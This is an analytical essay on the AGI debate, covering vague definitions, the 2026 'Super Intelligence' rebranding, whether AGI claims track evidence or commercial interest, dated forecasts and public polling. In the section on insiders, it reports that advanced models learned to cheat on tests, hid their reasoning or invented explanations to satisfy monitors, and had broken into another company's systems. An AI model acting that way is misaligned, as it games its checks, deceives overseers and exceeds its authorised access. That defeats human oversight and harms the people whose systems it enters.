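A more charitable view is that AGI is vague, as most useful words are. Toner gives love, life, justice and freedom as examples, and describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, AI could only do single jobs such as filtering spam, and it was so far from every definition of AGI that a vague term was good enough. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so that vagueness is now a problem. Someone who says "AGI" may mean a 2025 chatbot with a search tool, an AI that could run civilisation without people, or a conscious machine.

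Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same point, replying that the edges of a destination blur as you get close to it. London is a dot on a map of Europe, but people driving in through the suburbs could argue about where it starts. On this view, we should expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived as AI gets near it, and their disagreement doesn't show that the term was always meaningless.

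The lack of an agreed definition can't by itself explain the debate. The term had no agreed meaning in 2005 either, but hardly anyone argued about whether AGI had arrived, because no system came near any of the definitions. The ambiguity began to matter as systems improved, so the explanation from definitions depends on the explanation from progress.

The vagueness might also be permanent. *AGI is Here*, an online forum post, argues that even a crisp definition becomes vague when someone applies it to something complicated, and that using a word correctly just means using it in a way the audience will understand. The post still counts some definitions as wrong, because the term has to distinguish AGI from narrow AI. This is a sensible view of language in general, but an audience that includes engineers, investors and newspaper readers will not all understand "AGI" the same way.

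If AGI is merely a young concept, we would expect researchers to be replacing it with more precise ones, and to some extent they are. Todd describes terms from AI Futures, a forecasting group, such as an "Automated Coder", which could replace all the software engineers at an AI company, and a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could do all of its research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes of a "drop-in remote worker", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Toner suggests describing concrete milestones, such as space probes travelling at nearly the speed of light. None of these has displaced the term AGI. Todd admits that the AI Futures terms are "a lot less catchy", and that almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI".

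### Whether the concept makes sense at all

Some critics go further and say that there is no fixed endpoint for AI to reach. A column in Taipei Times (2025) argued that the idea of AGI depends on a human-centred view of intelligence, in which machines move up a single scale and at some point pass us. It argued that a language model might one day do almost any individual mental task as well as a person and still be "dumb as a brick" in an office. Goertzel similarly told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". A reader of Todd's essay added that human ability depends heavily on tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one, and still more with the right software, so "better than an expert" could mean many different things.

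The column's prediction about offices has only partly held up, since agents now complete long software jobs but still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of its staff. The argument about a single scale is stronger, and AI's uneven abilities support it, but it counts mainly against definitions that use one scale. The DeepMind paper and Agüera y Arcas both separate range from skill, so the objection does not defeat their versions of AGI. If the whole concept were incoherent, nobody could have filled in the table above, and most of its answers are not difficult.

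Todd also replies to the charge that the human level is arbitrary. He argues that AI with a narrower range of abilities than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can would add to the number of workers, which could produce much faster economic growth or leave people with little power. At the human level, AI could replace people in almost all work, even if nothing special changes in the machine itself.

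That reply assumes the change would come at a threshold. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, in an argument summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They think AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI will have its main effects through slow adoption over many years, not sudden breakthroughs. If they are right, AGI could have a clear meaning and still not be worth waiting for. This criticism is more useful than calling the concept incoherent, because events can count for or against it.

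### From AGI to "Super Intelligence"

When Toner wrote that it was time to move on from AGI, she suggested "superintelligence" as a possible replacement, which she thought was just as fuzzy but still far enough away to be useful. A reader commented that misleading definitions of that word were already appearing, and more appeared in 2026.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had been using the word "superintelligence" for months before the US government adopted it. South (2026), in *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*, reported in June that he had opened an earnings call by promising "personal superintelligence to billions of people". On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era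 of Super Intelligence'* prints the full text, which gives the "transformative capabilities" of current systems as the reason for the change. The newspaper adds that the aim was to improve AI's poor public image.

The order defines Super Intelligence as what existing federal law calls artificial intelligence. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, so a spam filter would probably qualify. By this definition superintelligence has existed for decades, but in the older sense it has not arrived. Whether "superintelligence is here" is true now depends on the definition used, as it did for "AGI is here".

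The order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private companies and contains no penalty, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. But it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider. If Congress passed one, it could change which products fall under laws that now refer to artificial intelligence.

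Trump has gone well beyond the order. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he criticised a Fox News journalist for using the old term and announced that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new one mandatory. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the post, in which Trump praises Atkins for liking "ACCURACY in language".

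Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'*, a hostile survey of executives for the technology site Gizmodo, found that Jeff Bezos liked the new term because nobody wants an artificial sweetener, and that Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce had renamed a product "SIForce". Pearl found no public use of the phrase by Altman and had heard nothing from Amodei since just before the order. According to the Russian site iXBT's *Альтман отказался переименовывать OpenAI в OpenSI* (2026), Altman thought "superintelligence" described current systems more accurately, but he expected people to go on saying "AI" and would not rename his company OpenSI. Altman had reportedly called AGI an irrelevant marketing term, yet he was willing to accept a grander word for systems that don't meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

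The split was clearest on the October earnings calls. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* cites a CNBC report that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had switched to "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept "AI". The Korean journalist Moon Young-soo found more mixed usage in *AI 대신 SI* (문, 2026). Musk used both terms in a single sentence on Tesla's call, and Microsoft kept "AI" in its results but used "SI" eight times in its letter to shareholders. Zuckerberg's choice of words is also weak evidence of pressure from Washington, since he was already promising superintelligence before the order.

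Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, went furthest by putting the new term in its accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches 'Financeable' Chips* reports that its "Super Intelligence (SI)" segment brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than its satellite internet business, Starlink. The segment rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. An investor who understood the label in its older sense would think SpaceX was already selling machines far more intelligent than people.

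## Whether AGI claims follow the evidence or commercial interest

People would talk more about AGI as AI companies grow whether commercial interest or technical progress drove the claims, so the general trend can't show which one does. The timing of claims is better evidence, because promotion can happen without a measured advance. The accuracy of predicted dates is also useful, since someone who is only selling has little reason to get the date right.

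### Nine cycles, January 2025 to November 2026

The table lists nine occasions when a claim about AGI, or something close to it, made the news. The third column covers only evidence that people outside the company could see at the time.

| When | Trigger | New public evidence | Who stood to gain | How the claim aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman writes that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI | None that week; OpenAI had shown results for its o3 model in December | OpenAI, shortly before Stargate | By August he was playing the term down |
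| January 2025 | Stargate launch; Son says AGI is coming "very, very soon" | None from SoftBank or OpenAI | SoftBank, OpenAI | Too vague to score |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | A better model, roughly on trend | OpenAI | Many users were disappointed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI sets dates for an AI "research intern" and an autonomous AI researcher | None with the announcement | OpenAI, then rewriting its Microsoft contract | The first date passed with no agreed way to check it |
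| January 2026 | Davos panel | Some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code | Anthropic, Google | Mostly repeated forecasts from 2025 |
| March 2026 | Huang tells Lex Fridman "we've achieved AGI" | None | Nvidia | He qualified it within two minutes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra launch, then Huang's post | Record scores on several tests, no gain on others | OpenAI, Nvidia | Disputed at once, still unsettled |
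| September 2026 | Trump's order renames AI "Super Intelligence" | None beyond existing systems | The White House, AI companies | Companies are split on the name |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proof, then reports that insiders fear unreleased models | A computer-checked proof | Anthropic, though its shares fell | The proof stands; outsiders can't test the fears |

Someone stood to gain in every row, so the fourth column is little help in judging whether commercial interest drove a claim. OpenAI alone joined Stargate in January 2025, raised up to $40 billion that April and rewrote its contract with Microsoft in October. In 2026 it agreed a $50 billion deal with Amazon in February, closed another funding round in March, rewrote the Microsoft contract again in April and filed for a share sale in June. Any AGI claim made from January 2025 to September 2026 would have fallen within three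 months of one of these events. Finding a deal close to every claim is therefore very weak evidence that the deals motivated the claims.

The evidence column is more useful, because a new model or result came with only three of the nine cycles. A fourth, Davos, had second-hand evidence from inside Anthropic, and in the other five people talked about AGI without new evidence. This weakens the view that progress sets off each wave, though executives see models months before the public does. When Greg Brockman put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI in the spring of 2026, the company had just finished the first stage of training a new model, codenamed Spud, according to R&D World. He may have been reacting to evidence the public had not seen.

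Big advances have also come without AGI claims. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, people argued about its danger, not about whether it was AGI, though Anthropic had as much to sell as OpenAI did. Whether an advance becomes an AGI story seems to depend partly on which company made it.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had encouraged high expectations for it. Many users disliked it, some because it replaced an older model whose manner they preferred, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". By METR's measure it was an ordinary step forward, able to finish software tasks that take people a little over two hours, but people were disappointed because OpenAI had promised more.

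Altman told CNBC the same month that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. He seems to have been constrained by the evidence, since it is hard to announce AGI when customers are complaining about the product. But that autumn he was using the term again, describing a "personal AGI" that would help people at work and in everyday life, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

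### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best test case because the AGI claim, the product and the money arrived at the same time. OpenAI had delayed the model in August for more safety testing, after finding that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI launched it on 3 September, within days of Anthropic, Meta and Google announcing updates to their own models. Axios reported that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI, in its largest training run so far, at the Stargate site in Texas.

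At the briefing, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying more bluntly, "I think we're there." Brockman also told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes, but Constantin points out that the review was voluntary and did not amount to approval.

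Belsunces Gonçalves wrote about promises set too far in the future for anyone to check. Brockman's claim was about the present, but it was similarly hard to check because he left it to people in the future to judge.

In the spring, he had given a standard that was easier to check. He said AGI would still be uneven but would be able to do "almost" any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra did not meet that standard. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on automating multi-step office work, up from 13.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

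The best evidence for Brockman's side came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve nearly all of them. In a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. In the standard setup, which erases that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models can be compared, it scored 62.7%.

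The higher score seems a fair measure of what Astra can do, since people also remember what they have just tried, but it is the wrong score for comparing Astra with its rivals. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praised the model in OpenAI's announcement. He also wrote on the foundation's blog that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

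OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the evidence on that measure was thinner. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Tech Trenches noticed that OpenAI left Astra's GDPval result out of both the announcement and the technical documentation, although it published plenty of other scores. The omission looks worse because Astra ranked well below where its predecessor had on a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general intelligence index, the same as Sol.

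Some of the published figures also changed. Live Science reports that an embargoed draft sent to journalists gave the ARC score as 98.6%. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's rate of invented facts from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attribute the changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with small adjustments to get the best possible score. A point or two on ARC doesn't affect whether Astra is AGI, but the changes suggest that someone was still polishing the numbers when the claim went out.

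OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sounded quite different from its president. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published with the launch, he wrote that AI can only ever "simulate facets of human behaviour". According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he ended by saying that OpenAI's larger research goals were still ahead. If the evidence had plainly established AGI, the head of research would have been the natural person to announce it.

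### OpenAI's contract and share sale

Under the terms in force until April 2026, the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* reports that the new terms continue the payments until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Siegler notes that Brockman alluded to this change at the briefing when he said that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger.

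Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new contract and the AGI era, and calls this "a sequence, not a motive". The order of events is evidence against the simplest commercial explanation. Under the old contract, declaring AGI could have saved OpenAI a lot of money, but it never did so. After April, a declaration would have saved it nothing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gives the immediate cause of the renegotiation as OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. But the new contract let Brockman use the word without starting a dispute with one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so his use of it is weaker evidence of what he believes.

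OpenAI's planned share sale gave it a more obvious reason to impress people. On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, a week after Anthropic disclosed the same step. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* puts OpenAI's latest valuation at $852 billion and Anthropic's at $965 billion, and predicts that both will seek more than $1 trillion. OpenAI was therefore about to seek money from the same investors as a more valuable rival.

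US securities law limits how much a company can promote its prospects while it prepares to sell shares. This may be why Brockman offered a personal opinion and the launch materials contained no formal claim, though neither he nor OpenAI gave that reason.

### Huang's post

Jensen Huang had less at stake in Astra itself than in the chips used to train it. His "AGI has arrived" post of 6 September also credited Nvidia's hardware, saying that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more Nvidia GPUs were about to come online. The Free Press Journal misreported the first figure as 100,000 "systems" of a kind that holds 72 chips each, which would make more than seven million chips.

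Eleven days earlier, on a call with investors, Huang had called AGI a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks. He argued that what mattered was that AI now did profitable work and needed more computing power. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* compares the two statements, which share only the advice to buy more chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* cynically concludes that AGI matters to Huang as a reason for OpenAI to run several times as many Nvidia chips.

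Huang probably didn't need the publicity. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was more than double the figure a year before, and $89 billion of it came from data centres, according to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. But his claim has the least evidence behind it of any in the table. He gave no definition or test result, and he had dismissed the idea less than two weeks earlier. UNIAN also reports Marcus's reply that such a bold conclusion needs a clear definition and proof that the model meets it.

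### What companies put in securities filings

Official filings are a better guide than posts on X to how seriously executives take AGI, because a company that misleads investors in its filings can face lawsuits and fines. The Motley Fool, an American publisher of investment advice, searched filings for "AGI", "superintelligence" and three related terms. Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that 29 companies have used such language about their own business since January 2023, and that 21 of them first did so after June 2025. The publisher makes its money from people who follow the stock market, so it has a reason to make a trend look important, but others can easily repeat the count.

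The number of companies using the terms rose from two in the second quarter of 2025 to four, seven, eight and then eleven in the second quarter of 2026. It rose whether or not a quarter had a famous launch, which doesn't support the idea of sudden waves, at least among corporate lawyers. The rise is consistent with both explanations, since AI was improving and companies were raising money throughout.

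The details support the commercial explanation. Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity or part of their strategy, and six as a risk. Nine first mentioned AGI in a document for selling shares or other securities, and another fourteen in a press release filed with the regulator. Some of the growth comes from copied text. Amazon and AMD are on the list because they filed announcements that included OpenAI's standard description of its mission, so each new OpenAI partner can add to the count without having a view of its own.

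Companies rarely mention AGI in their annual reports, where they describe their business and its risks in full. Of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta mentioned AGI or superintelligence. Meta wrote that the arrival of superintelligence is hard to predict, which is much more cautious than Zuckerberg's promise to bring it to billions of people. None of the 15 annual and quarterly reports Nvidia has filed since 2023 mentions AGI.

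Huang may still believe what he posted. Lawyers dislike undefined terms such as AGI, and Nvidia can describe its sales without using the term. Meilin Quinn, an analyst at the Motley Fool, is waiting for companies outside technology to start listing AGI among their business risks. That would be more persuasive than a chip maker's enthusiasm, because a company gains nothing by telling investors that a machine may replace its products.

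### Ten dated forecasts

Forecasts can be checked for accuracy if they include an outcome and a date by which it should happen. Most of the executives' best-known forecasts include both, at least roughly.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | What it covers | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | 50% chance | 2028 | Human-level AI | Open; no longer looks rash |
| Musk, April 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Missed |
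| Altman, September 2024 | Possible in "a few thousand days", though "it may take longer" | None fixed | Superintelligence | Nobody can score it |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Agents that materially change what companies produce | Half right: agents spread in programming, but most organisations hardly changed |
| Amodei, early 2025 | A model at the level of a Nobel laureate | 2026 or 2027 | Work across many fields | Open; closest in mathematics |
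| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Code in general | Missed, though by January 2026 some Anthropic engineers wrote none |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | AI with "research intern" capabilities | September 2026 | Significantly faster human research | Arguably met; no agreed test |
| Amodei, January 2026 | "might be six to 12 months away" | July 2026 to January 2027 | "Most, maybe all" of what software engineers do | "Most" is arguable, "all" has not happened |
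| Musk, January 2026 | AI might be smarter than any individual human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | General intelligence, undefined | Not met on any broad definition |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance | End of the decade | All human cognitive capabilities | Open |

Of the four forecasts whose deadlines have fully passed, two failed, one was half right, and whether OpenAI achieved its "research intern" is a matter of opinion. OpenAI could point to the hundreds of mathematical results that its unreleased model produced in October. A sceptic could reply that most people wouldn't expect a "research intern" to solve famous problems but be unable to do office work reliably.

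This record looks bad for the executives, but the method is biased against them. By December 2026 only short forecasts have come due, and these could be wrong by predicting AGI too early but had little room to predict it too late. A forecast of AGI in 2060 won't count as a mistake for decades, unless AGI arrives first and everyone agrees that it has. The table can show that Musk was too optimistic in 2024, but not that the people who disagreed with him had better judgment.

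Cautious forecasts can fail too, and in 2026 several were badly wrong about events that are beyond dispute. On the Riemann hypothesis, Terence Tao's forecast was about 24 years too late and the typical Metaculus forecast was about nine years too late, though neither Tao nor the Metaculus forecasters had anything to sell. Executives have tended to be too early about ordinary work and the economy, while experts have been far too late about problems that a computer can check. Executives who extrapolate from their best test results to all work will forecast too early, even if they are sincere.

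Belsunces Gonçalves suspects that shifting AGI timelines reflect funding cycles. If so, the dates predicted by people raising money should change with their funding needs. Musk's dates did change, and each new one was about as far off as the last had been when he gave it. But Legg's date of 2028 comes from the early days of DeepMind, long before anyone paid billions for AI, and Hassabis and Amodei gave much the same dates in 2026 as they had the year before, despite enormous funding rounds in between.

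### What outside forecasters expect

People without a commercial interest in AGI have changed their forecasts much more. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier arrival. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, forecasts for questions that define AGI by tests of ability, some including robotics, went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. The central estimates from the markets and the computing models were in the 2030s. The researchers' median of 2047 is later, but it comes from the 2023 survey, the oldest of these estimates.

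The companies' timelines were still shorter than all of these. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, by 2030 at the latest. But the gap between their forecasts and the markets' is now only a few years, and it narrowed mostly because outsiders moved towards the companies. The commercial explanation does not predict this, because if executives had simply invented their timelines for investors, independent forecasters should not have moved closer to them as the evidence came in.

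A critic can answer that outside forecasters are not very independent. They read the same headlines, listen to the same podcasts, and may treat a billion-dollar investment as a sign that investors are well informed. RAND's review does so explicitly, describing capital spending as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Critics of hype see the same spending as the reason for the claims about AGI. Both can be true, but a forecast that relies on the spending can't serve as independent support for the people seeking the money.

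Sarma and colleagues also concede that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to learn from, so nobody can say which method to trust. They say planners should drop the longer timelines if AI finishes software projects of several weeks without help, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Although their report is a study of independence, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, with people directing and checking them. Its forecasts also predate Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the rest of 2026's mathematics, so outside estimates have probably changed again.

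### Whether insiders believe their own claims

Concern among AI companies' own staff suggests that the companies' claims about AGI are not only marketing, since their staff would know if they were. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Their main worries were that models rewarded for passing tests learn to cheat, and that the most advanced ones had reportedly hidden their reasoning or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

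The employees' warnings are better evidence of sincerity than anything an executive says on stage. The employees spoke anonymously, so they gained no fame, and some of them feared that their bosses would put profit before safety. The story hardly helped sales either. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Democratic politicians called for oversight and that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price that morning. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, since one congressman compared the report's importance to that of the previous day's news about Nvidia.

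The two dozen people are a small part of two large companies, and they may have been the most worried. Their fears are also more about control than AGI. A model that is very good at breaking into computers can be dangerous to release without meeting Hassabis's or OpenAI's definition of AGI. Because nobody outside the companies can examine the unreleased models, the report is good evidence of what insiders believe but much weaker evidence that they are right.

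Their leaders had been saying similar things in public. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though he added that this did not mean halting training. Two days before the Axios report, Pachocki called for "common limits" on the whole industry and published figures on OpenAI's training progress, and Altman endorsed the essay. The Freedom Bunker post *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) collects these statements and mocks the warnings as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

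The mockery is partly fair, because common limits would suit companies that are already ahead. But the limits would also cap the product on which two valuations of nearly $1 trillion depend, so calling for them is hard to see as a sales pitch. The companies' sacrifices are a better guide to their motives than their statements. OpenAI delayed Astra in August for more testing, and Live Science reports that it later abandoned the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Holding back a finished product is expensive, so somebody at OpenAI presumably took the danger seriously. The company may also have been worried about legal liability, since its models had broken into another company's systems in July.

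## What the public knows and expects of AGI

Most people, unlike executives, forecasters and AI company staff, don't need a view of AGI for their work, and pollsters seldom ask them for one. Surveys usually ask about AI in general, and the few questions that come close to AGI use phrases such as "more intelligent than people". Separating four questions makes the answers easier to interpret: whether people have heard of AI, whether they know what it is, when they expect it to match human beings, and how they feel about that prospect. American polls cover awareness and feelings thoroughly but barely cover timing.

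### What people have heard and what they know

*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Some 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48% had heard a lot. The share who had heard a lot rose by about seven points a year, from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, and then almost stopped rising. The 2026 figure is harder to compare with the earlier ones because Pew dropped a short introduction to the question that year.

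Another survey shows a levelling off. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, covers two survey rounds, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. The share who had heard a great deal or a lot about AI was 45% in the first round and 43% in the second, even though Huang's podcast remark and the Mythos announcement both came between the two.

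Awareness of AI varies widely by age and education. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that, in a 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The share was 60% among people with postgraduate degrees and 38% among those with a high school education or less.

People are using AI much more without feeling any better informed about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, in which 14% felt they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount and 19% hardly anything. The first two groups made up 45%, compared with 47% in April 2025. Over the same year, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Respondents were rating their own knowledge, though, and someone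 who uses a chatbot every day may become more aware of what they don't know.

Pew also asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction such as "The Terminator" and "2001: A Space Odyssey", and 3% named search engines. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT and someone who thinks of the Terminator will probably give different answers about whether AI can match a person, even if they agree about what AI can do today.

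### When people expect human-level AI

Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025) gives one of the few figures for AGI by name. In its poll, just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. This is a share of people, so it isn't directly comparable to the 50% probability Demis Hassabis gives for the same period. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 would probably say they don't expect it, so the poll is compatible with a public that thinks AGI is fairly likely. The headline figure also comes without a definition of AGI.

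For a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would one day lead to machines that could match people at every kind of job. Those who said yes then chose the period in which they expected this to happen.

Of the Swedish respondents, 72% said human-level AI would never happen. About 13% expected it within ten years, another 10% within 11 to 20 years, and only 5% later than that, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it puts the public's expectation of AGI beyond 20 years. Among those who did expect human-level AI, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039, which is in the same decade as the central estimates from prediction markets. The main disagreement was therefore over whether it would come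 at all, rather than when.

Three-quarters of the people invited did not take part, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest. The survey also took place more than two years ago, before most of the progress that now drives the debate.

The best evidence of a trend is a question that the polling company YouGov has repeated in the United States, which asks how likely it is that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". In March 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 13% of 1,132 adults thought it already was, 25% thought it very likely and 22% somewhat likely, a total of 60%. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that the shares among 1,099 people were 10%, 20% and 24%, a total of 54%. The share answering "not likely at all" rose from 9% to 14%.

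The six-point fall is only just larger than sampling error, so it is weak evidence that Americans are losing faith in AI's prospects. But they clearly did not become more convinced during a year in which AI improved quickly and outside forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. If companies announce AGI to persuade the public that it is coming, the answers to this question show no sign that they are succeeding.

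In the 2026 survey, YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks, now and ten years from now. The table gives the share of respondents who said AI was, or would be, much or somewhat better.

| Ability | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
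| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

People expected a decade of progress to make little difference, apart from modest gains in medicine and driving. Many probably answered about both today and 2036 from a general feeling about AI, since about a fifth were unsure on most items and few people have a reason to work out what software will look like in 2036. A less likely explanation is that they think AI is near its limit. Each person saw only 15 of the 22 abilities, so gaps of two or three points are not meaningful. Overall, respondents expected far less than Dario Amodei, who predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacentre" within a few years.

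### How the wording changes the answer

Two YouGov polls from the summer of 2026 show how much an answer can depend on the question. In a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov asked how AI's thinking and reasoning abilities compare with those of humans. 17% said AI was better, 21% said it was about the same and 43% said it was worse. Less than seven weeks later, YouGov asked 1,110 people whether AI could think better or worse than "the average person". According to YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% said better, 25% the same and 29% worse.

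The 30-point swing more likely came from the wording of the question than from AI's improvement in those weeks, which was hardly enough to explain it. "Humans" can suggest the best that people have ever done, while "the average person" suggests someone ordinary. Definitions of AGI differ in the same way. Hassabis's standard includes Einstein, while the Google DeepMind paper's requires only the level of the median skilled person. People who have never heard of either definition still answer differently when a pollster switches from one standard to the other.

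Answers in the July poll also varied with the person or skill that AI was compared with. On factual questions, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse, but on questions requiring creativity, 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse. While 52% rated AI above Donald Trump and 19% rated it below him, slightly more people rated it below the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson than above him. More people also rated AI above themselves than below. Democrats were more likely to say that AI thinks better than Republicans do, and Republicans were more likely to say that it thinks better than Democrats do, so some of these answers have little to do with AI.

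Most people have had no need to form a settled idea of human-level AI, so their views are easier to sway. When polled, they work out an answer from the wording of the question. A question about AGI has to explain the term first, and that explanation largely shapes the answers. Even questions about ordinary AI include an explanation. Before asking people what they know about AI, Quinnipiac describes it as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do". This description presents AI as a substitute for people, which someone who thinks of AI as a search engine would not do.

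Similarly, 28% of respondents to the Swedish survey expected AI that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, but 34% expected superintelligent machines that humans could not control. This is puzzling because a machine that could outwit everyone would presumably be able to do their jobs. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs such as plumbing or nursing, which a clever machine without a body could not do, and others may have been thinking of films. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their wording made people more sceptical, as the question about occupations did with AI researchers.

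Future of Life Institute (2025), a US survey by a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority expected someone to develop "superhuman" AI. Sweden's 34% may be lower because the surveys differed in country, year and question. Only the Swedish question also required respondents to expect that people would lose control.

Answers to questions about human extinction vary just as much. In the spring 2026 survey, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the June poll for The Economist, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone will die. Quinnipiac University's second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

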